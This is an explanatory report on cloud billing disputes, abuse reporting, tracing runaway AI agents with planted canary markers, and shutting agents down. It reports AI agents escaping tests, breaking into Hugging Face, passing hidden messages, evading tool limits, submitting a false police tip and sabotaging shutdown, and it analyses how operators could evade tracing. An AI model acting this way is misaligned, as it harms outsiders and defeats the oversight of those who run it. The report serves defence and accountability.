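After a refusal, the customer can ask for a supervisor or post on the provider's forum. Staff there sometimes take up individual cases, and one employee offered to look at Wang's after the final decision. Formal proceedings are slower. A US customer of AWS must send a letter describing the claim to AWS's registered agent before starting arbitration, and can't join other customers in a class action. A qualifying claim can go to small claims court instead, which may suit someone who disputes $3,700 and can't afford a lawyer. An arbitrator has to apply AWS's agreement,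 including the clause that makes customers responsible for unauthorised use.

### Card chargebacks

A customer who paid by card can also ask the bank that issued the card to reverse the payment, which is called a chargeback. The bank asks the provider for its side, and the provider can respond with the customer's account registration, the contract and records of requests made with a valid key. The bank then decides who keeps the money.

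A 2024 AWS help page suggests contacting the card issuer, but this advice is for people who find an AWS charge on their card and can't trace it to any account. Someone whose stolen card number was used to open an AWS account never agreed to AWS's terms, whereas an account holder whose key was stolen did, and gave AWS permission to charge the card.

A successful chargeback reverses only the payment. The provider can still claim that the customer owes the money, charge interest and suspend the account for non-payment. On a $14,000 bill, interest at 1.5 percent a month comes to $210 a month. AWS can also charge any other valid payment method on the account, and can end the contract if the customer hasn't paid within 30 days of a suspension. Google can add the cost of collecting the debt, including lawyers' fees.

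Suspension can do a customer more harm than the disputed bill. Danan's company uses Google Maps in its product, which might have lost its maps too if Google had suspended the account over a chargeback for Gemini. Google may also respond to a chargeback by treating the customer as a payment risk and requiring prepaid credits. A chargeback is therefore safest for customers who have moved their important services elsewhere or can manage without the account.

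### Reported outcomes

The table lists the last known outcome of ten disputes. Apart from Wang's, they all involve stolen or suspected stolen credentials.

| Account holder | Product | Bill | Last reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm in Mexico | Gemini | $82,314 in two days | Google indicated that the charges would stand |
| Isuru Fonseka | Gemini | $17,000 | Reimbursed after press coverage |
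| Three-person agency | Claude on Amazon Bedrock | $14,000 in one day | Not reported |
| Tyre shop in Brazil | Gemini | About $14,000 | Asking for a refund |
| Lyahn Wang | Google Vertex AI | £11,550 | Reduced to £2,887.72, further reduction refused |
| Rod Danan | Gemini and Veo | $10,138 | Refused, then reimbursed after press coverage |
| Pablo Ariel Fahnle | Gemini | About $4,368 | Waiting for a decision |
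| Anonymous Google customer | Gemini | About $3,700 | No meaningful answer after more than ten days |
| Customer with a suspended project | Gemini | $1,900 | Asking for a refund |
| Owner of a small app | Gemini | $213 | Refused |

The largest bill, $82,314 over two days, went to a firm with three developers that normally spent $180 a month on Gemini. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports that a Google representative cited the company's "shared responsibility" model, under which customers must protect their own credentials. One of the developers said the charges would bankrupt the firm and filed a report with the FBI. Daily spending rose from $6 to about $41,000, nearly 7,000 times the normal rate. The developer's figure of a "455x spike" is lower because it compares two days of charges with a whole month's. A provider should be able to detect such a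 jump easily, which strengthens the case for waiving the charges even if the customer leaked the key.

Only three of the ten customers report getting any money back, but providers may refund a larger share of disputed bills than this suggests. Most of these cases come from forum posts by people who were still asking for help. Someone who received a full refund within two days had little reason to post, and many people never return to a thread to report how their case ended.

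The distortion could be large. Suppose a provider receives 1,000 disputes and refunds 900 of them. If one in 100 of the customers who got refunds posts about it, and one in five of the 100 who were refused does, the forum will contain 9 reports of refunds and 20 of refusals. A reader would estimate the refund rate at 31 percent when it is 90 percent. The posts could also overstate the refund rate if customers with small losses gave up without posting.

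The posts also give only the customer's side. A customer may leave out an earlier warning or misunderstand how a key leaked, and the provider usually can't discuss the account in public. The amounts they report are more reliable than the explanations, since customers can copy the amounts from a bill but often have to guess how a thief got in.

Publicity may help customers get refunds, but these cases don't prove it. Google reimbursed both customers whom The Register named, and it had already refused Danan once, so the timing suggests that the coverage mattered. But journalists tend to pick people with strong cases, whom Google might have repaid anyway. Wang's story got 1.2 million views on social media within 48 hours, but Wang had not reported a further reduction by the time the forum thread ended.

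## How outsiders report abuse and trace an agent's operator

Someone whose network is scanned or flooded with traffic from another person's cloud account has only their own logs to start from. The logs record the sender's internet address but not the sender's name, so the first step is to find the company that rents out the address.

### From a log entry to an abuse contact

Suppose the owner of a small web server finds that a machine at the address 203.0.113.25 tried 4,000 of the server's ports in one minute. (Ports are the numbered channels on which a computer's services listen.) The five regional registries that allocate the world's internet addresses each offer a free public lookup. The owner enters the address and gets the name of the organisation that holds it, usually with an email address for abuse complaints. If AWS holds the address, the lookup returns Amazon's name, and only AWS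 can tell which customer was renting the machine.

The owner should first consider whether the traffic really came from the address it shows. A scanner needs to receive replies, so it normally uses its real address. Some floods need no replies, so the sender can put a stranger's address on the traffic. An owner who reported that address would be accusing an uninvolved person.

For attacks over a network, AWS's *Abuse reporting FAQs* list the evidence to send:

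- the type of abuse
- the dates and times, with the time zone
- the source addresses, ports and protocols
- the addresses or domains under attack, with their ports and protocols
- log extracts that show how intense the activity was and how long it lasted

The time of an attack matters as much as the IP address, because addresses constantly pass from one cloud customer to another. According to AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs*, the company works out who is responsible partly from the address that was active when the reported activity happened. If someone in New York reports a July attack at "2:10 p.m." and AWS reads that as universal time, it will look up whoever held the address four hours before the attack, which may be a different customer.

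Anyone can report abuse to AWS, whether or not they are a customer, by email or through a web form, which AWS says is faster. Someone reporting many addresses, for instance after a scan from a 30-server cluster, can email a spreadsheet with the address, time and log lines for each. AWS has no interface that would let a victim's software file reports automatically. In an old support thread, *how to report another aws server has performed vunerability scanning*, a user whose server had been scanned by another AWS server got an error when submitting the form and emailed the logs instead.

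### Whether an unwanted scan counts as abuse

AWS defines abuse as any use that breaks its service terms or acceptable-use policy. Its instructions for reporting abuse list port scanning, intrusion attempts, and floods as reportable activities. AWS's *Securing compromised EC2 instances implicated in abuse reports* uses a slightly narrower phrase, "unauthorized port scanning or network probing".

The word "unauthorized" leaves room for argument. Unlike DN42, the public internet has no policy on scans and nobody who could authorise a scan of all of it, yet universities and security companies regularly scan most of it to count vulnerable machines. A complaint about three stray probes is therefore weak, while one reporting that 4,000 probes a minute made a server unusable is much stronger. AWS seems to agree, since it asks for evidence of intensity and duration.

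Other companies' policies vary in how clearly they prohibit port scanning. As of 2025, Google Cloud's acceptable-use policy banned illegal activity, malware and violations of other people's legal rights, but did not mention scanning. Microsoft's terms for Azure forbade attempts to gain unauthorised access to any network or to disrupt it. A flood of traffic would clearly break that rule, but a slow scan might not. Hetzner, a smaller German host, explicitly prohibited its customers from scanning other people's networks. A scan's victim would therefore have had the easiest argument against a Hetzner customer and the hardest against a Google one.

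### What AWS does with a report

AWS sends the reporter an automatic confirmation. Its Trust & Safety team then reviews the evidence, may ask for more, and identifies the customer who was using the address. The team sends that customer an abuse notice, which includes the complaint and may include the log extracts. Because the customer may be the attacker, reporters should leave out anything about their network that they wouldn't want an attacker to know.

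The customer can fix the problem and explain how, or argue that the activity isn't abusive. If the customer doesn't answer within 24 hours, AWS may block the resources or suspend the account. The customer can ask for more time, though AWS describes extensions as exceptional.

AWS gives no target time for resolving a case and asks people not to file duplicate complaints while they wait. It emails the reporter when it considers the matter resolved, but does not reveal who the customer was. AWS says that it mediates between the two sides where needed, and that it shares information only if the party who controls the resource agrees. An outsider who wants a name to claim compensation will usually need a court or the police. The report is still worth keeping for such a claim because it shows when the provider learned of the problem.

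There are good reasons for this secrecy. If a provider named the customer to anyone who filed a report, stalkers and companies curious about their competitors could file reports just to get names. Reports are also only accusations, and some are wrong. In comments posted about three years ago under AWS's instructions, one customer complained that false spam reports had interrupted their business, and another described months of generic replies while they replaced servers and tried other fixes. Acting on every complaint immediately would help victims of real attacks but hurt customers like these.

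AWS's 24-hour deadline for a customer to answer an email suits a hacked server better than a runaway agent. The whole DN42 incident, from the first deployment to the operator's shutdown, lasted about 24 hours. At its planned speed, the agent would have sent about a petabyte (a million gigabytes) in a day.

### Evidence that reports get problems fixed

AWS says that many reports end with the customer removing the content or stopping the activity, but gives no figures. The best-known measurements are old and concern hacked websites. For *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?* (2012), Vasek and Moore sent detailed notices about some websites that were spreading malware in the autumn of 2011, brief notices about others, and none about the rest. Within a day, 32 percent of the sites with detailed notices were clean, compared with 13 percent of those with no notice. After 16 days, the figures were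 62 and 45 percent. Sites with brief notices were cleaned up at roughly the same rate as those with none.

Detailed reports worked better than brief ones, which supports AWS's request for a long list of evidence. But more than a third of the sites that received a detailed report were still infected after two weeks.

Li and colleagues (2016), in *Remedying Web Hijacking*, followed 760,935 hijacked websites that Google detected between July 2014 and June 2015. When Google contacted a site's owner directly, the chance of a cleanup was over 50 percent higher and the infection was at least 62 percent shorter. The messages may not explain all of this difference, because Google could write directly only to people who had registered with its tools for website owners, and they were probably more attentive than the average owner.

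Like the owner of a hacked website, the operator of a runaway agent usually wants the problem to stop once they know about it. A hacked website can infect visitors for weeks, so a notice that takes three days to work still prevents most of the harm. The same notice could be too late for an agent, which can do all of its damage in an afternoon.

### What changes when an agent sends the traffic

AWS's procedure depends on a responsible person reading the notice. AWS sends it to the account's main contact address and, if the customer has added one, to a separate security contact. On larger support plans, AWS also tells the staff who look after the account. A hobbyist may have opened the account with an address they rarely check, and a firm may have used the address of an employee who has since left. It is also easier to abandon servers rented by an agent than servers rented by hand, because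 the agent's operator may not know they exist.

If the operator has also put the agent in charge of email, the notice reaches the agent. The agent might delete the servers, which would be the best outcome and faster than any human response. Or it might send AWS a prompt, polite reply from the customer's own address, saying it has solved the problem when it hasn't. Letting an agent act on such mail is also dangerous because a stranger could forge an abuse notice to get healthy servers deleted.

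An agent can also use several cloud providers at once. If it splits a scan evenly among three, the victim has to send three reports, and each provider sees only a third of the traffic. One provider may decide that its share is too small to matter. If another shuts down the agent's servers, the agent can start replacements at the third.

The DN42 volunteers avoided most of this because the agent introduced itself and answered questions, and its operator read the thread. Most outsiders can't tell whether an agent is involved. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected an automated attack on its systems in the summer of 2026, contained it and began to reconstruct what the attacker had done. The attacker was an OpenAI agent that had escaped from a test. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), nothing in the traffic gave Hugging Face a standard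 way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene. OpenAI had separately noticed something odd in the test, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

### Tracing an agent through its model provider

Chocron and colleagues observe that the evidence is split between the victim and the model provider. The victim can see what the agent does but not which account is behind it. The model provider logs everything the agent's software sends to the model, along with the account that paid for each call, but doesn't know which of its many sessions is causing trouble. They propose putting a recognisable marker, called a canary, where the agent will read it. When the agent passes the text to its model, the marker appears in the model provider's log.

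The request has to come from an authorised investigator, such as a police force or a cloud provider's abuse team, so that model providers don't have to judge requests from the general public. The procedure has four steps:

1. The investigator takes the victim's report, works out what the agent is reading, and plants a secret marker there.
2. The investigator notes when the agent read the marker, and sends the marker and a short time window to each participating model provider.
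3. Each model provider searches the sessions that were active in that window.
4. A model provider that finds a match can warn, slow down or suspend the account. It can also return the result to the investigator, who may need a court order to learn the customer's name.

Suppose an agent opens hundreds of refund requests an hour in a shop's support chat. At 10:42 a.m., an investigator has the shop answer one of them with a made-up case number, KX-48213-QV. The model provider then searches its logs from 10:41 to 10:43 for that string. Since nobody else has used the number, one matching session is enough to identify the account.

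If the agent contacts only targets it chooses itself, the investigator has to guess where it will go next and place a marker there. This is easy when the agent is working through a company's servers in order. A wrong guess wastes time but doesn't implicate anyone, because a marker that no agent reads never appears in a log.

Searching for an exact string works as long as the operator isn't trying to hide. In the tests, a search recovered every reference code that had reached the model. Some codes never reach it, because an agent may summarise a page before passing it on. When a language model wrote the summary, codes in the eight most durable placements on a web page still got through more than 60 percent of the time. Codes in visible text and file names got through more often than codes in a page's invisible data.

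A malicious operator can defeat fixed strings by having software reword everything before the model reads it. The investigator can instead use properties of the content, such as an angry caller, a particular topic or the layout of a page. Each property is common, so the investigator picks a secret combination. The tests on conversations used a list of 30 properties, which gives 142,506 possible sets of five. If three of the five are enough for a match, an operator who knows the list but not the chosen set must remove 28 of the 30 to be certain of escaping. The chosen properties also tend to be ones the agent needs for its work, so removing them makes the agent worse at it.

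### How well the markers worked

Chocron and colleagues tested combinations of five properties on synthetic conversations, on web pages and on an agent that attempted 15 hacking exercises. The table shows how many marked sessions the search found with no evasion, after software had paraphrased the text, and after software given the list had tried to replace each property. The last column shows how many unmarked sessions the search matched by mistake.

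| Setting | Properties needed for a match | No evasion | Paraphrased | Properties replaced | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Detection was weakest in conversation, where an informed adversary escaped four times out of five. Using more properties helps. With nine, replacing them reduced detection only from 100 to 84.7 percent and visibly damaged the messages, which grew to about twice their length and lost more than a quarter of their names and numbers. The detection rates for web pages and hacking exercises may be inflated, because the marked samples were longer than the unmarked ones and so gave the detector more material to analyze.

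False matches are a more serious obstacle than they appear in the table. If a large model provider has a million sessions active in the window, a rate of 1.5 percent produces 15,000 innocent matches. With stricter settings (six of nine properties), the false-match rate for conversations fell to 0.2 percent, but the detection rate also fell, to 79 percent. Even with those settings, 2,000 innocent sessions would match, too many to review during an attack.

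A second round with a new secret combination could reduce the number of false matches. If the errors in the two rounds were independent, only about 4 of the million innocent sessions would match both times, and the search would find the right session about 62 percent of the time. In practice the errors would probably overlap, because a long and varied conversation is more likely than a short one to match any combination. A match on properties is therefore a reason to start an inquiry, but it isn't enough to justify cutting someone off.

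The method works only when a company hosts the agent's model and logs the calls. It can't trace operators who run a downloadable model on their own hardware, or those whose model provider has agreed not to keep the text of their requests. Many capable agents, including some that criminals use, depend on hosted models, but open models are good enough for plenty of harmful work.

The marker works only if the model reads it, which is a problem in cloud abuse because the model doesn't read replies to a flood of traffic. The DN42 agent planned to leave the scanning to servers and small programs, with the model seeing at most a summary of the results. A marker in one machine's reply would probably have been left out of that summary. The volunteers would have had more success putting the marker in the registry discussion, where the agent read and answered their comments.

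Even a perfect match identifies only an account, which may not belong to the culprit. In the $14,000 theft, a trace would have led to the agency whose keys the thieves used. If a software company runs its customers' agents under one account, the trace leads to that company, which then has to search its own records to find the customer responsible.

### Requests that identify themselves

An agent can also identify itself from the start by signing its requests. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of matching digital keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Its software uses the secret key to sign each request to a website. The website fetches the published key and checks the signature to confirm that the request came from that company, not an impostor. The technique builds on an internet standard from 2024. Cloudflare began promoting it for bots in 2025 under the name Web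 Bot Auth, and OpenAI adopted it for its ChatGPT agent the same year.

A website can check an agent's signature immediately, without an investigator or a search of logs. It can also let known agents in and turn unsigned ones away. But signing is voluntary, and the agents most likely to cause trouble are the least likely to sign their requests. A signature also typically identifies the company behind the service, not the customer who set the task. Signatures apply only to web requests, so port scans and floods of raw traffic don't carry them.

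| | Abuse report | Planted marker | Signed request |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it works | After the harm starts | While the agent is still reading | From the first request |
| Whose help it needs | The cloud provider's | An investigator's and the model provider's | The agent's own operator or service |
| What it identifies | A cloud account, known only to the provider | An account with the model provider | The owner of the signing key |
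| Port scans and floods | Covered | Covered only if the model reads the replies | Not covered |
| Main way it fails | Wrong time or forged address | Model runs on private hardware | Agent doesn't sign |

The methods can work together. A website owner who receives a signed request from a misbehaving agent knows which company to contact, and a marker could then help that company find the customer. For the DN42 servers, though, an ordinary report to AWS would have been the most direct route.

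### Harm that nobody notices

Each of these methods except signing starts when someone notices a problem. In October 2026, the Philadelphia police learned about an agent's false tip only because the company responsible told them.

On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect information about open cases. The model filled in the form, posing as someone who might know something about one of the murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

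The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The tip therefore did little practical damage, but the police were angry. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports their complaint that nobody had told them for months. Police officials later met Anthropic's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026).

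The police couldn't have filed an abuse report, because they didn't know anything had happened. If the spam filter had let the tip through, a detective would have seen a message that looked like any other and might have spent days on it. Nothing about a single submitted form suggests that an agent sent it, so there would have been no reason to plant a marker. A signature on the request could have helped if the site had been set up to check for one.

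Anthropic disclosed the case in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others in which Claude

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the US. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic called the real-world impact of its own model's conduct minimal. Because the names are withheld, outsiders can check that assessment only when an affected organisation comes forward publicly, as the Philadelphia police did.

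Fortune quotes Anthropic's term for most of this behaviour, "persistence", which means that Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping when it can't finish a task. Persistence would make abuse reports less effective, because if a cloud provider blocks an agent's server, the agent may work around the block by starting again elsewhere.

Companies have also missed more serious intrusions. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during security tests, and two of the companies hadn't noticed, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026). The tests' designers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

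Anthropic found those three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its tests. The search missed some transcripts, and in August the company discovered a fourth intrusion, which dated from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. A first pass over roughly 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

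A search on that scale suggests that model providers could handle the much smaller search for a planted marker, which involves a known string and a window of a few minutes. It also shows how much harder a search is without a victim's report to narrow it down. Anthropic was searching records of its own tests and internal work, but to look for unnoticed harm by customers' agents, a model provider would have to search customers' private sessions, and many customers would object.

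Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October cases, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This protects outsiders from Anthropic's tests, but not from agents that its customers run.

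## Suspending accounts and shutting agents down

When a provider accepts an abuse report, or an account holder finds an agent out of control, someone has to decide what to switch off. Revoking one key may leave most of the harmful activity running. Suspending the whole account stops the agent's servers, but also everything else the customer runs there, which can take hours to restore.

### From a single key to a whole account

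The table lists the options from narrow to broad. It describes how AWS and Google Cloud generally worked as of 2025.

| What goes off | What stops at once | What keeps running or costing money | What the customer may lose | How to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | New requests that use it | Everything the agent has already started | Nothing stored | Reactivate it or issue a new one |
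| Network path | Most traffic to and from a server | The server, at full price | Unfinished transfers | Reverse the rule |
| Server | The programs on it | Its attached disks, and all other servers | Data in memory or on built-in disks | Start it again |
| Service | New use of that service | Other services and stored data | Work in progress | Switch it back on |
| Project | Most of what runs in the project | Other projects, and possibly storage charges | Stored data, if deletion follows | Fix the cause, then appeal to the provider |
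| Account | Everything under the account | Fixed commitments, and possibly storage charges | Access to its own data, at least for a time | Wait for the provider, then restart each part |

Whoever is stopping a runaway agent should usually disable its credential before shutting down its servers. On AWS, though, disabling a key doesn't cancel temporary credentials the agent has already obtained with it. An administrator has to revoke those separately or wait for them to expire, which can take hours.

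Cutting the network path is the best choice when a server is harming outsiders. It stops the flood or scan and keeps the server's memory intact for anyone investigating what the server was doing. The account holder keeps paying for the server while it is disconnected.

Deleting is more drastic than suspending. A Google customer who shuts down a project has 30 days to restore it, but Google deletes some of the project's stored data sooner. AWS lets customers reopen an account within 90 days of closing it.

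In the DN42 incident, revoking the agent's key would have left the existing servers running. Cutting them off from the internet would have protected the hobbyists' network, but the operator would still have had to pay for the servers.

### Quarantined keys and suspended projects

Providers also act without being asked. When AWS finds a customer's key in public, it quarantines the key's user by attaching a policy that forbids certain actions, but it doesn't revoke the key. AWS does this automatically for keys it finds by scanning public code on GitHub (Clark, 2024, *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy*).

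The policy, which AWS last edited on 16 March 2026, has nearly 100 entries, covering actions such as starting servers, creating new users and keys, buying reserved capacity and calling models on Bedrock. Anything already running keeps running and costing money. AWS emails the customer and opens a support case with instructions. In a notice quoted by mangchhe (2024), AWS also told the customer that exposing the key violated the AWS agreement, which could weaken a request for a refund.

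A list of forbidden actions will always have gaps. The current list doesn't forbid creating databases or load balancers, so a thief could still run up a bill if the stolen key's permissions allow it. AWS keeps extending the list, and added about 29 actions in October 2024.

An article reposted by ThreatCluster argues that AWS should deactivate leaked keys, even though that may break customers' software. AWS quarantines them instead, saying it wants to avoid affecting existing resources. But the quarantine also blocks reading stored files, so it would break a website that uses the key to fetch its pictures from AWS storage. That weakens AWS's case for leaving a stolen key partly usable.

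Quarantine doesn't stop a runaway agent whose key never leaked, because AWS looks for exposed keys rather than strange behaviour. It may not have helped in the $14,000 theft either, since the thieves took those keys from a rented server, where a scan of public code wouldn't find them.

Google suspends whole projects when it suspects a hijacking. *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* (2026), a forum post by gem-inc-2026, describes a prototype that had been idle for five months. On 28 April, a thief used its key to run up about $6,000 in charges in roughly 40 minutes, and Google's systems suspended the project shortly afterward. A budget alert had gone out, but it did not stop the charges. At an average of $150 a minute, a suspension ten minutes earlier would have saved about $1,500.

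*Urgent Request for Remediation and Compensation Plan* quotes a suspension notice telling the customer that someone had probably stolen a published key. By then Google had charged the customer's card five times, in amounts that rose from $100 to $1,000. The customer still had to ask whether the suspended project would incur more charges.

Google's systems don't always act this fast. The theft that cost a Mexican software firm $82,314 went on for two days. It's also unclear whether Google's systems would react to a runaway agent. Such an agent uses its owner's valid key, often from the owner's usual address, so its activity may look like a customer running a big job.

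### What the contracts let providers do

As of 2025, AWS could suspend a customer as soon as it gave notice if the customer's use posed a security risk to AWS or anyone else, might be fraudulent, or could expose AWS to legal liability. It could also suspend customers who broke the agreement or didn't pay. Customers still owed any fees that built up during the suspension.

Google normally gave customers 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable-use policy. It could suspend them at once if it suspected unauthorised access or thought their use might harm its network or other customers, but then had to give the reason if asked, unless the law forbade this. Microsoft agreed to suspend no more of a service than was reasonably necessary, and to give reasonable notice unless it believed it had to suspend immediately.

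These clauses are broad enough to cover almost any runaway agent that harms outsiders. They give the provider a right to act, but they don't give outsiders any assurance that it will.

### Who asks, and how the provider checks

An account holder can stop anything in the account within seconds or minutes and doesn't have to give a reason. The provider checks only that the person has signed in, ideally with a second factor such as a code from a phone. An account holder who has lost access has to prove their identity to support staff first, which takes much longer. An operator who isn't the account holder, such as a contractor, can stop the agent's software but may not have permission to delete the servers it started in a client's account.

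AWS examines the evidence outsiders submit, without requiring them to prove who they are, and normally gives its customer 24 hours to answer (see the previous section).

A court or regulator has to convince the provider's lawyers that an order is genuine and that the company must obey it. The lawyers have good reason to check, since someone could forge an order to shut down a competitor's servers. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers who posed as police with an urgent request. A judge can issue an emergency order within a day, but the person requesting it must first work out which company to name.

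Governments can move faster. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law article, recounts how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down, according to the headline of an Axios report that Perez cites. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including any business whose agents depended on them. Full access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

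The operator can also tell the agent to stop, but this is the least reliable method. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task, even after being told to allow the shutdown. Those scenarios were artificial. In a benchmark of realistic situations, models resisted shutdown in about 16 percent of cases.

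Agents can also obey the wrong person. In one case from *Agents of Chaos*, a stranger changed their display name to match the owner's and told an agent to shut down. The agent did so, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges. A stop command therefore needs the same identity check as a purchase. It should also act on something the agent doesn't control.

### Stopping the servers or stopping the model

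An agent that rents servers from AWS may itself run elsewhere. The software that passes messages between the model and its tools may be on the operator's laptop, the model at a model provider, and the rented servers at two or three cloud companies. If AWS shuts down the servers it hosts, the agent can keep working on those at the other companies.

By suspending the account behind the agent, the model provider can stop every part of the agent that needs a decision from the model. No new instructions then reach any of the clouds, whether or not the agent cooperates.

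However, the servers keep running and the agent can no longer delete them, as with a spending cap on the model. Whoever is in charge should therefore revoke the cloud credentials and cut off the model at about the same time, save the agent's list of what it started, and then remove the servers one provider at a time. If the servers are attacking somebody, cutting off their network access should come first.

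The model provider's ability to shut an agent down also has limits. An operator can move the agent to another company's model, or to an open model on private hardware. A software company may run hundreds of customers' agents through one account, so suspending that account to stop one customer's agent would stop all the others. The model provider also has to know which account to suspend, and in July 2026 the company best able to stop the agents took a week to realise that they were its own.

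### How OpenAI's agents were stopped

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, in an environment supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Agents that were meant to work separately began cooperating, got out, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The table lists the attempts to stop them. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | Event |
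|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring flags odd network activity. On-call staff trace it to the test and advise that the run doesn't have to stop |
| 5 July | After agents overload an internal software store, OpenAI takes it offline and revokes their credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the intruder's network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
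| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI leads staff to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies discover that they are investigating the same incident |
| 23 July | OpenAI staff report that everything using the main model's family is shut down |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and its derivatives |
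| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version |

Hugging Face's reconstruction begins on 9 July with the agents' escape and ends at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Several of the company's security tools raised alerts, but nobody connected them in time, and much of the activity took place on a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then revoked the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines, reported the attack to the police, and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

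This protected Hugging Face but didn't stop the agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that from 13 to 19 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster. Hugging Face had no way to prevent that.

The agents also ran part of the attack through a third company, the cloud platform Modal, where they had taken over an application that a customer had left open to anyone on the internet. According to the Hugging Face timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from there while it was fighting off the intrusion. Modal says its own platform was never compromised. If Modal or its customer had closed the application, the agents would have lost that base but kept running at OpenAI.

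The connection was discovered almost by accident. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked some of them because an intruder had used them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs these events from a conference talk by OpenAI. It dates OpenAI's first contact, as a worried customer, to 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI's report does.

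OpenAI acted quickly at first, once it understood what was happening. In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used to pass messages. Later that day, OpenAI blocked the test from running. Finding every copy of the model took nine more days, even though OpenAI owned all of them.

OpenAI had the authority and the technical means to stop the agents on 27 June, two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. Its staff saw a warning and judged that they didn't need to stop the agents. Another team had noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages, but the people who led the response on 5 July didn't know what that meant.

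OpenAI has since reversed the default, so staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI is also building a system that ends a test when nobody answers the alert. The new rule might have led to a pause on 27 June, but that might not have been enough, because OpenAI did interrupt the tests on 5 July and restarted them two days later. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That's plausible, but it made the claim after studying exactly how these agents behaved.

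### Suspending the wrong customer

A rule that favours suspension will sometimes lead a provider to suspend the wrong customer. On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software. According to Railway's *Incident Report* on the outage (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), Google suspended the account incorrectly, through an automated action that affected many accounts, and gave no warning.

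Railway filed an urgent ticket at 22:22 UTC and had access to its account again at 22:29. The outage lasted about eight hours. Lifting the suspension didn't restart anything, and the parts came back separately:

- The first disk returned at 23:09 and the last at 23:54.
- Servers began to recover at 01:30.
- The network was back at 01:38.
- Customers could open the dashboard again at 02:55.
- Railway moved from repairs to monitoring at 06:14.

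The damage also spread beyond Google. Railway ran some customers' software on its own machines and on AWS, and that software kept running. But Railway's network relied on a system at Google to find it, so it also became unreachable once the network's stored routes expired. Then GitHub, which many customers used to sign in, began limiting Railway's requests because so many arrived at once.

Railway has over three million users, who run about 10 million services, databases and similar systems on it, according to TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026). No estimate of their total losses has appeared. InfoQ (2026) quotes one business customer who made an emergency move to Azure the next day, and reports that Google hadn't publicly explained the suspension. Railway accepted responsibility for depending so heavily on one supplier and plans to keep Google only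 as a backup for its most important traffic.

Deletion can do more harm than suspension. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted infrastructure belonging to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with 615,000 members. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) dates the start of the outage to 29 April. Members couldn't log in for more than a week. Google attributed the deletion to its own configuration mistake, so this wasn't a failed attempt to stop abuse, but it shows how much harm an automatic process can do if its last step is irreversible. Backups with another provider helped UniSuper recover.

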